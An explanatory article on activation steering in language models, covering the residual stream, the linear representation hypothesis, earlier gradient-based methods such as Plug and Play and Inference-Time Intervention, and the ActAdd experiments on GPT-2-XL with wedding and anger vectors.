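# Steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, from activation addition to sparse-autoencoder features

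## What it means to add a vector to a language model's activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations, its internal state while it runs. The model's weights, which were set during training, and the user's prompt stay the same. In an example from *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate" added to its activations, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Other names for this kind of work include activation engineering and representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the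 field, drawing on more than 130 papers.

### The forward pass and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run of the model is called a forward pass.

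In the forward pass, the model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. These vectors then go through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The unembedding step then compares the final vector at the last position with one stored vector per vocabulary token and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer.

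Each layer computes a result and adds it to the activation it received, so the activation at any depth is the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2-XL, the model with 1.5 billion weights that Turner and colleagues used for many of their tests, the width is 1,600.

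A steering vector is one more term in that sum. Later layers have no separate input through which to tell it from the output of an earlier layer. A layer starts by multiplying the stream h by a matrix W, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

W(h + c·v) = Wh + c·Wv

The layer therefore gets its usual input plus Wv scaled by the coefficient c. If W sends v to zero, the layer gets nothing extra. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that some parts of models do this. A vector added at layer 10 is thus still present at layers 11, 12 and onwards unless a later layer removes it, and attention can carry its effects to the positions of later tokens. The study *Talking Heads* traced how early layers in two language models write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later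 layers read it from there.

The extra signal is proportional to c, but doubling c can change the output by much more or much less than twice as much. Most models normalise the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a very large c·v shrinks everything else in the stream to almost nothing. The layers also apply non-linear functions after the matrix multiplication.

### One formula, four choices

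Nearly all the methods in this field share the same operation:

h' = h + c·v

Here h is the activation before the intervention, h' the activation after it, v the steering vector and c the coefficient. Researchers also use this update to steer image generators, and *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a variety of methods for such models that are all equivalent to the update with a fixed v. The update takes a few lines of code, which pause the forward pass at some layer, add the vector and let the pass continue.

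Steering methods differ in four choices, and most are named after one of them, the source of v. Turner and colleagues subtract the activations on one prompt from those on another. Others average this difference over many pairs of prompts, train the vector, or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations.

The layer matters because a vector added too late leaves few layers to act on it, while one added very early enters before the model has built much of a representation of the text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that many studies favoured the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, steering worked best at layer 15 for six concepts, including truthfulness and refusal.

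The residual stream has one activation per token, so the user must choose which token positions receive the vector. Turner and colleagues add theirs at the start of the prompt and rely on attention to spread the effect to later tokens. Other methods add the same vector at every position, including those of tokens the model generates, so it continues to act directly throughout the answer.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the intervention. A coefficient of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative one pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly because the amount added is the product c·v, so a vector twice as long needs half the coefficient to have the same effect. Turner and colleagues typically used coefficients below 15, with the raw difference between two activations as v.

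### The linear representation hypothesis

The algebra above shows only that later layers will respond to an added vector. The usual reason to expect a change that a person would recognise, such as kinder or more formal text, is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If it holds for sentiment, positive and negative texts differ along roughly the same direction whatever else they are about, and moving an activation along that direction changes the sentiment it represents.

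Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people had been making when they used the phrase "linear representation". Under the subspace claim, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". Under the measurement claim, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) predicts the value of the concept. Under the intervention claim, which steering relies on, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

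For the final step of the model they proved how the claims connect, and the core of the argument is short. Let h be the last activation and u(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(h·u(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

h·(u(queen) − u(king))

Adding c·v to h changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c·v·(u(queen) − u(king)). If all the male-to-female differences point the same way, any v with a positive dot product with that common direction raises the odds of the female word in every such pair, and raises them more as c grows. If v is also at right angles to the English-to-French differences, the odds of "roi" against "king" stay the same for any c. Ideally, steering would work this way, changing one concept with no off-target effects. This is possible for concepts that can vary independently, as gender and language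 can. Park and colleagues found directions of this kind for a variety of concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights.

This proof's formula for the probabilities holds only at the last layer, but people mostly steer in the middle layers, where many non-linear steps still follow. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear structure shows up most clearly in the middle layers when the theory covers the last one.

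How well the hypothesis holds up in general depends largely on the version. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) holds that empirical work "overwhelmingly" supports it, while *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false". The second paper is rejecting the strong version, that every feature is a direction, and it grants that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. The weak version, that some features are directions, has far more support. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is too safe, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". They would rather test the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of texts at a time.

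The choice of feature can matter a great deal. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes. Probes for black against white discs were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "mine" against "yours" were 99 per cent accurate. The activations represented the board linearly, but according to whose discs they were rather than their colour. Even 99 per cent accuracy shows only that one can read the board from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that direction to choose its moves, one has to change the activation and watch the output.

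The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days in order around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day falls some number of days after another. The researchers still count the circle as linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane within the activation space. But this is a serious problem for steering, because no single vector moves every day to the next one. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday, when added to Friday, gives a point outside the circle on Thursday's side.

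*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curve changes behaviour smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the curve exists. They moved activations around the weekday ring of Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps at layer 2 and found that the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed fast in between, as one would expect of seven separate states. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Moving along the ring had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted, although one might expect time of day to fill the gaps between the days. A straight shift off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. Clock time can therefore be steered with a plain added vector, even though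 the weekday has no single direction at the same token position.

Curvature can also cause unwanted changes in the output when a vector seems to work. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations from which a model predicts numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. It steers from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 using the difference between the two average activations. The mean moves, but when it reaches 500, the distribution is much wider than the one the model produces when its input has a mean of 500. This is because the straight line between the two averages leaves the curved region where such distributions lie.

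Models also seem to hold more features than the residual stream has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates the consequence with three directions in a plane, which cannot all be at right angles to one another, so pushing along one must disturb another. Park and colleagues' theorem, in which steering changes one concept without changing others, depends on those right angles.

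In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) treat the hypothesis as the foundation of the whole field, though they acknowledge that nobody has proved it. Steering probably doesn't need the full hypothesis to be true. A steering vector works if, for one concept and the activations that actually occur, a single direction shifts the output as intended. This can be true for sentiment but not for weekdays in the same model, so each vector has to be tested.

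### What counts as optimisation

Turner and colleagues describe their method as free of optimisation. Optimisation here means fitting numbers by gradient descent, which involves computing how a small change in each number would alter some measure of error, changing all the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeating. The term does not cover trying out different settings, which Turner and colleagues did a good deal of, usually by searching a grid of coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. It also does not cover training the language model itself, since every method starts with a trained model.

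| Where gradient descent enters | What it fits | What one more behaviour costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Nothing: the vector comes from subtracting or averaging recorded activations | A few example texts and forward passes |
| Once, for all concepts | A dictionary of features for the model's activations | A search through the existing dictionary |
| Anew for each behaviour | The vector itself, or a classifier from which it comes | Another training run |

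These cases nearly match the three families of methods in the survey by Wehner and colleagues: those that record activations on chosen inputs, those that learn features without labels, and those that adjust a vector until the model gives the desired outputs. The exception is a method that records activations on chosen inputs and then trains a classifier on them, which involves gradient training for each behaviour even though the method never optimises an output.

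Gradient descent needs a backward pass through whatever it trains. When the training signal is the language model's own output, that pass also goes through the language model, which takes more memory than running it. Subtracting activations needs only forward passes, so any machine that can run the model can produce a vector this way.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and a measure of damage

Prompting changes a model's input tokens, fine-tuning changes its weights through further training, and steering changes its activations while leaving the tokens and weights alone. A user can adjust the steering coefficient by any amount, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. The vector also takes up no room in the context window, the limited span of text that a model can process at once. However, steering requires access to the activations, which companies that sell models through an online interface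 generally do not give. Turner and colleagues concede that prompting takes fewer resources and is more flexible, and they doubt that an added vector could teach a model a new skill, as fine-tuning can. Some steering is equivalent to editing weights. An MLP layer ends by adding a fixed vector, the bias, so adding a constant steering vector to the layer's output at every position is the same as adding that vector to the bias, which is one set of the model's weights.

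Many experiments measure the effects of steering with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. A model that gave equal probability to 20 possible tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. Researchers use perplexity to check whether steering has made texts on a topic more probable, which would lower their perplexity. They also have a second model score the steered output, where a higher perplexity suggests that steering has made the text less fluent.

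## Earlier work: vector arithmetic and steering vectors found by gradient search

Researchers were doing arithmetic with learned vectors ten years before activation addition. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Turner and colleagues name such analogies as a forerunner of their method, together with 2016 work on image generators that turn a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. In that work, Larsen and colleagues and White each shifted latent vectors along a direction that corresponds to smiles.

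Steering a language model differs somewhat from vector arithmetic with word2vec or an image generator. With word2vec, the sum is used only to look up the nearest word. An image generator computes an output from the shifted vector, but that vector is its input. Activation addition changes a vector in the middle of a computation, where the later layers received only the outputs of earlier layers during training, so it was not obvious that adding a vector there would produce sensible behaviour.

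### A maze agent steered by subtraction

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a network that does not process language. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The network, which has 3.5 million weights, takes a picture of the maze and gives a probability to each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or standing still). During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

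About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, 32,768 in all. Mini and colleagues recorded these activations with the agent at its starting square, once in a maze with cheese and once in the same maze without it. They subtracted the second recording from the first to get a "cheese vector", then added this vector, multiplied by a coefficient, to the activations wherever the agent was in the maze. They measured the effect in 100 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. A coefficient of −1 substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese, while a coefficient of +1 didn't change it.

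The researchers computed a second vector from the difference in activations between a maze and a copy whose open path reached higher into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, which was the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector. The researchers could also add the corner vector and subtract the cheese vector in the same run and get both effects, although they had expected the two to interfere.

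The cheese vector seems to have carried information about where the cheese was, rather than a general attraction to cheese. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The first write-up of the project, a forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that a vector from one maze worked in other mazes with cheese in the same location. Adding the vector may have done nothing because the network already had information about the cheese's location.

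The post then extended the idea to language models, conjecturing that one could run a model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice completions, take the difference between the activations as a "niceness vector", and add it to the model's activations. In a follow-up, Turner, who supervised the maze project, stressed that the method changed the agent's goals without gradients or fine-tuning. *Activation Engineering*, an index of LessWrong posts, dates the first maze post to 11 March 2023 and the first post on steering GPT-2-XL with an added vector to 13 May.

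### A classifier's gradient at every token

People who wanted to steer language models before 2023 mostly searched for the change to the activations by gradient descent. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) started from a piece of probability theory. A language model gives p(x), the probability of a text x. What one wants is p(x|a), the probability of the text given an attribute a, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule,

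p(x|a) ∝ p(a|x) · p(x)

so a large general model can supply p(x) and a very small "attribute model" can supply p(a|x). For topics, the attribute model was just a list of words, and its score was the log of the total probability that the language model gave to those words as the next token. For sentiment, it was a classifier with a single layer and roughly a thousand weights. The language model was a GPT-2 with 345 million weights, which stayed frozen.

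The method changes the stored keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens, and not the residual stream directly. Call them H and the change to them ΔH, which starts at zero. Before each new token, the program runs the model forward, scores the attribute, and runs a backward pass to find the gradient g of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH. It then updates

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

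where α is the step size and γ sets how strongly the length of the gradient is evened out. After 3 to 10 such updates the program runs the model with the changed history, samples a token, and begins again for the next one. There is no steering vector that one could save and reuse, because the change depends on the text so far.

The updates alone soon produced unrealistic text that satisfied the attribute model. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unmodified model, and mixed the two sets of probabilities before sampling. People then rated 420 samples per variant across seven topics. They judged 11.1 per cent of the unmodified model's samples to be on topic, against 46.9 per cent with the gradient updates. Generating several samples and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest raised these shares only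 slightly, to 15.8 and 51.7 per cent.

For sentiment, however, the gradient updates alone did slightly worse than picking the best of several unmodified samples. The updates raised the share of samples with the right sentiment from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, while picking the best raised it to 41.5 per cent. The updates alone also cut the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Combining the two techniques raised the share to 73.7 per cent, with a fluency rating of 3.29.

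The topic experiments suggest that changing activations does more than promote a list of words, because related words that were not on the list also became more likely. In a sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". In one comparison, 47.8 per cent of the full method's samples were on topic, compared with 35.7 per cent for a simpler baseline that reweighted the output probabilities directly.

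### One vector for one sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did search for a fixed vector, and theirs is the paper that Turner and colleagues cite for the term "steering vector". The target was an exact sentence. For a sentence x of T tokens, they looked for

ẑ = argmax over z of Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), z), summed over t = 1 to T

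ẑ is the vector that maximizes the sentence's probability when added to the model's activations. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts z from random starting values for up to 500 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. To test ẑ, the researchers gave the model only the vector and a start marker, let it pick the most probable token each time, and compared its output with the original sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, 12 layers and a width of 768.

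They measured the match with BLEU-4, a score based on shared runs of up to four words, where 100 means perfect recovery. The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The score depended heavily on where they added the vector. After the attention part of layer 6, it was 100 when they added the vector at every position and 99.8 when they added it only at the first. It was 34 at the embedding and 6.7 just before the unembedding. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, eight searches from different random starts all recovered the sentence, and the average of the eight vectors usually did too.

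Subramani and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that the model already encodes the information needed to write the sentence. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 1,536 bytes, and they estimated that a 128-word sentence takes only 896 bytes as plain text, so the vector could simply be storing the text. To check this, they searched for vectors for shuffled sentences and for random strings of tokens. Recovery was worse for shuffled sentences than for real ones and worst for the random strings, so the vectors must rely to some extent on the model's knowledge of English. However, making a model repeat one sentence is a much narrower effect than making it more polite on any subject.

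Their style-transfer experiment came closer to that. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, found a steering vector for each sentence, and subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other. This is a difference in means, but it uses vectors found by gradient search instead of recorded activations. To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they found its own steering vector and added the difference, multiplied by a coefficient. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at a coefficient of 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When they steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

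A classifier scored the new sentiment, and BLEU measured how much of the original wording survived. On both measures the method did about as well as an earlier system that Shen and colleagues had trained for the task on labelled data. It remained competitive with only ten sentences per class. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, although their results came from a different test set. The more lasting result is that simple subtraction gave a direction for sentiment once the vectors had been found, though finding them still took a lot of computation.

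### Inference-Time Intervention

By June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues had a method that subtracted recorded activations directly (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023). Turner and colleagues describe it as independent of their own work. The method started from the finding that linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers.

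Li and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which people often repeat misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers, which made 5,918 labelled pairs, and ran the model on them. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the residual stream. The researchers trained one probe per head to separate true from false answers. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

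At each of these heads, the intervention adds

α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction, σ the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α the strength, which they set to 15 after trying a range of values. The addition happens again at every token the model generates. A fixed matrix carries each head's output into the residual stream, so all the shifts within one layer amount to adding one constant vector there. The method is therefore activation addition, with a different vector at each affected layer.

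Trained probes decide where to intervene. For the direction θ, the researchers compared the probe's weight vector with the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, which requires no training. They scored each by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 per cent without intervention, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe's weight vector and 42.3 with the difference in averages. The probes still mattered for choosing heads, because intervening at all heads reached only 35.4 per cent.

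These scores come from finding the directions on half of the questions and testing on the other half. A separate comparison limited the methods to 5 per cent of the questions, or about 40. The intervention raised LLaMA-7B from 30.5 to 43.5 per cent, ahead of fine-tuning on the same questions (36.1) but behind putting worked examples in the prompt (49.5). Using the examples and the intervention together gave 51.4. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained the most, rising from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent with half of the questions. The abstract calls this figure "truthfulness", but it is the combined score.

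Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers, and a human check showed that they slightly overrated truthfulness. Stronger interventions also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rose and then fell as α grew. Without retuning, the same directions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, which is modest evidence that the directions captured more than the style of TruthfulQA.

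### What a new target cost

The bill for steering towards something new came at different points in the three language-model methods.

| Method | Work for a new target | Extra work while generating |
|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | A word list, or labelled texts and a small classifier | 3 to 10 gradient updates for every token |
| Subramani and colleagues | Up to 500 gradient steps per sentence, and 200 such searches for a change of sentiment | A vector addition, after a new search for each sentence to be rewritten |
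| Li and colleagues | Dozens of labelled examples and one probe per attention head | Close to none |

The Yelp experiment used 200 searches of up to 500 steps each, for a maximum of 100,000 forward and backward passes before any sentence was rewritten. ActAdd replaced these searches with forward passes on two prompts and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The computational saving over Inference-Time Intervention was smaller, because that method trained its probes without a backward pass through the language model. ActAdd needed neither the labelled dataset nor the probes, but the layer had to be chosen by trial and error.

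## Activation addition from a single pair of prompts

Turner and four colleagues presented activation addition (ActAdd) in May 2023, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. They had first called it "algebraic value editing", but Turner dropped that name because it implied that the method edited a model's values, and nobody knew what those were. A paper, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, followed in August 2023. The October 2024 revision is titled *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and includes tests on newer models such as LLaMA-3. Its abstract still states that ActAdd needs no "machine optimization".

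Subramani and colleagues had already steered a language model by adding vectors found by gradient search. Turner and colleagues claim to be the first to do it with vectors that needed no training. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick did something similar in a paper from the same month as Turner's. They took the vector that one MLP layer adds to the residual stream when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding it in an unrelated text turned "China" into "Beijing".

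### The algorithm

ActAdd takes a contrast pair, the user's prompt, a layer l and a coefficient c. With "Love" and "Hate" as the contrast pair, it works as follows.

1. Split both texts into tokens and pad the shorter one on the right with spaces until the lengths match. GPT-2 keeps "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" gets one space.
2. Run the model on "Love" and record the activations just before layer l, one vector for each token position. Call them h⁺.
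3. Do the same with "Hate" to get h⁻.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
5. Start a forward pass on the user's prompt. Just before layer l, multiply the difference by c and add it to the prompt's activations, starting at the first position. Then let the pass continue.

For a contrast pair that is n tokens long, the activation at position i becomes

h'_i = h_i + c · (h⁺_i − h⁻_i) for i ≤ n

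and stays the same at every later position. The "steering vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, a different one for each position, whereas Subramani and colleagues added the same vector wherever they intervened. With "Love" and "Hate" the sequence affects only the first few tokens of the prompt. The model predicts the first new word from the prompt's last position, which the addition usually doesn't touch. The effect gets there through attention.

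The forum post illustrates the operation with a pretend model whose activations are single numbers. The prompt "I love dogs" has four positions, one for each word and one for a marker that the software puts at the start of every text. The text " wedding" has two positions, the marker and the word, with activations of −10 and 36 before layer 6. The example leaves out the subtraction and uses a coefficient of 1.

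| | Opening marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before layer 6 | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Wedding vector | −10 | 36 | none | none |
| After the addition | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

A coefficient of 2 would add −20 and 72 instead, giving −30 and 92.

A real counter-prompt removes the change at the first position. In GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the opening marker is the same in every prompt. Subtracting gives −10 − (−10) = 0, and the marker in "I love dogs" keeps its activation of −10. If the counter-prompt were a single space with an activation of 6 at the second position, the addition there would be 36 − 6 = 30, and the activation at "I" would go from 20 to 50.

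The same cancellation applies to any opening shared by the two texts. One pair in the paper is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". They differ only in the last word, so the difference between their activations is zero at every earlier position, and all of the steering comes from the position of that word.

Ordinary prompting is a special case of activation addition. Adding a prompt's embeddings to a residual stream of zeros at layer 0, with a coefficient of 1, is equivalent to running a forward pass on that prompt. ActAdd lets the user change the layer and the coefficient, and subtract activations as well as add them.

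The vector can also be added later in the prompt. Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector at the front, middle and end of "I went up to my friend and said", and generated 100 completions for each position. The completions averaged 0.70 wedding words with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but those from the end position were incoherent. With the vector at the end and a larger coefficient, the most probable words after "said" included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". A reader of the post noticed that these are all good continuations of the word "wedding". Where the vector is added, the model predicts what should follow the steering text rather than what should follow the prompt. They therefore used the front position in their other experiments.

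### Weddings in GPT-2-XL

Most of the tests use GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model and the third one the researchers tried. With smaller versions of GPT-2, they could not tell whether the steering was failing or the model was too weak to write sensible text.

They steered completions of "Did you know that" towards weddings at a range of layers and had a language model judge whether each completion was on the topic. At the most effective layer, more than 90 per cent were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. This figure measures only how often the topic came up, so a model that just repeated "wedding" would also score well.

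To see how the vector affects the probabilities of individual words, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a" and added the vector for " weddings" minus the vector for a space at layer 16. "Wedding" was already a likely continuation and became the most probable one. "Game", "show" and "conference" became less likely, while neutral words such as "great" and "new" hardly changed in probability. The researchers also calculated each token's contribution to the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. "Wedding" contributed 0.781. The next largest contribution was 0.024, from "br", which starts "bridal".

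The token "bride" became about five times as probable on average over a larger body of text. Two of the tokens that rose most, "OG" and "08", are unrelated to weddings. The authors guess that GPT-2-XL stores them in directions that overlap with wedding-related ones, which would be a small example of the superposition problem.

The main test of damage compared the model's perplexity with and without steering. GPT-4 wrote one summary of trends in the wedding industry and another of trends in shipping, and the researchers split both into sentences. For each sentence, they divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A ratio below 1 means that steering made the sentence more probable. They scored each sentence separately because most positions in a long text are far from the vector, and including them would have hidden any damage near it. They left out the positions that the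 vector changes directly, reasoning that the model never generates text from them.

The vector's effect depended heavily on the layer where it was added. Before layer 9, it clearly raised perplexity on the shipping sentences. Between layers 10 and 17, it lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping ones. A Wikipedia description of Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread gave curves of the same shape as the shipping text. At layer 16, the effect on wedding sentences grew as the coefficient rose to 3, but above 3 the model began to get worse in general. Many of the authors' showcase examples use larger coefficients or earlier layers, and the authors concede that some of these settings probably harmed the model.

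They then compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

| | Sentences about weddings | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, layer 16, coefficient 1 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" placed before the text | 0.890 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that tokens became about 14 per cent more probable on average (1/0.875 ≈ 1.14). The extra word helped almost as much on wedding texts, but it made the tokens of the other sentences about 12 per cent less probable, whereas the vector barely changed their probability.

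This is good evidence that adding a vector differs from adding a word, but weak evidence that steering beats prompting, because nobody would write a prompt that way. The authors point this out and suggest that a sensible prompt would be more like "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot." They did not test such a prompt, and later benchmarks with properly written instructions have been much less favourable to steering.

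The researchers also tested a vector made from the word "worst" on 100 positive, 100 neutral and 100 negative Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet. It lowered perplexity most on the negative reviews, as they had hoped, but from layer 4 onwards it also lowered perplexity on the neutral and positive ones. The vector seems to have raised the probability the model gave to reviews in general, as well as to negative ones. The researchers took the lower perplexity as a sign that the model was undamaged, but it also shows that a vector made from one word can affect more than the intended property.

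They also tested whether the model kept its general knowledge. They gave it sentences missing the last word, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", and checked whether the right answer ("water") was among its most probable tokens. Steering had little effect on performance.

### Is the vector just an extra word?

The simplest explanation of ActAdd is that it has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 includes the difference between the two words' embeddings, and that difference alone might produce the entire steering effect.

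To find out, the researchers took only the difference between the embeddings and added it at layer 20. The completions of "I think you're a" were no angrier than usual. The model did write insults when they added the normal vector, which is recorded at layer 20. This doesn't settle the matter, because embeddings are much smaller in magnitude than activations at layer 20, so the embedding difference may have been too small to have a noticeable effect.

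A second experiment controlled for the vector's size. They recorded the difference just before layer 2, where activations have already grown a good deal, and added it at layer 20. Some completions became insults, while others called the reader "a very nice person". Multiplying the vector by about 2.9, to match the length of the one recorded at layer 20, strengthened the effect, but the layer-20 vector was still more effective. When the prompt ended in "you're" instead of "you're a", neither early recording had much effect, while the layer-20 vector worked with both endings. So the layers before 20 appear to add something useful to the representation of anger, beyond making it larger.

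The Eiffel Tower example also suggests that the vector does more than add tokens to the text for the model to copy. The contrast pair capitalizes "Eiffel Tower" and the prompt doesn't, so GPT-2 splits the two into different tokens. That difference should have interfered with copying, yet the steered model still connected the tower in the prompt with Rome.

### Larger than the activations it joins

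A steering vector can be much longer than the activations it is added to. The researchers compared the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector with the length of the activations to which they added it. With a coefficient of 1, the two were about equal in most layers. But this vector works at a coefficient of 10, which makes it nearly ten times as long as the activation. After the model rescales the sum to its standard size, roughly 10/11 of the content at that position comes from the vector and 1/11 from the prompt.

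The authors were surprised that the model still wrote coherent text. Part of the reason is probably that "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens each, so the addition swamps only "I" and "think" in the prompt "I think you're". By layer 20, the later positions have also had twenty layers to attend to those two words, so the model does not lose the beginning of the sentence.

The rescaling also limits the effect of a very large coefficient. The vector makes up about 91 per cent of the sum at a coefficient of 10, and raising the coefficient to 2,000 only increases that to 99.95 per cent. When the researchers tried 2,000 with this vector, the model still wrote readable English.

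Size alone does not produce the effect. Adding random vectors matched to the anger vector's length at each position changed nothing visible at a coefficient of 1. At a coefficient of 10, the text shifted somewhat (the model began calling Shrek "she") but was about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence. The random vector thus spreads a larger change over many tokens without giving the text a particular topic, while the anger vector makes a smaller change that a reader can recognise.

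The comparison is also evidence against the simplest explanation of the wedding results, that any disturbance to GPT-2-XL's activations would change the subject. But a vector made from random typing ("fdsajl; fs" minus spaces), scaled to the length of the anger vector and multiplied by 1,000, did make the model write keyboard-mashing nonsense. The activations for random typing presumably do represent something, namely text that looks like random typing.

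### Adding part of a vector

Turner also wondered whether adding only some of the vector's 1,600 numbers would work. He put the chance of failure at 75 per cent, because he expected a vector with half its numbers removed to point in a completely different direction. The researchers took the first n numbers of a wedding vector, set the rest to zero, and added the result before layer 6 with a coefficient of 4. They generated 100 completions for each of six prompts at each value of n and counted the wedding words.

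The count rose fairly smoothly with n. This is less strange than it first seems. If the length of a vector is spread evenly over its d numbers, the cosine of the angle between the full vector and its first n numbers is

√(n/d)

which is 0.71 when n is half of d. A vector at right angles to the original would give 0, so half of a steering vector still points mostly the right way. A later layer that detects weddings with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers would get, on average, n/d of the full signal.

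One of the six prompts, "I went up to my friend and said", did not fit the pattern. For this prompt, the first 1,120 numbers had a stronger effect than all 1,600. The authors took this as a hint that GPT-2-XL stores whatever drives the wedding talk in particular coordinates of the residual stream, though they called their account "highly speculative", and a single prompt is weak evidence for it.

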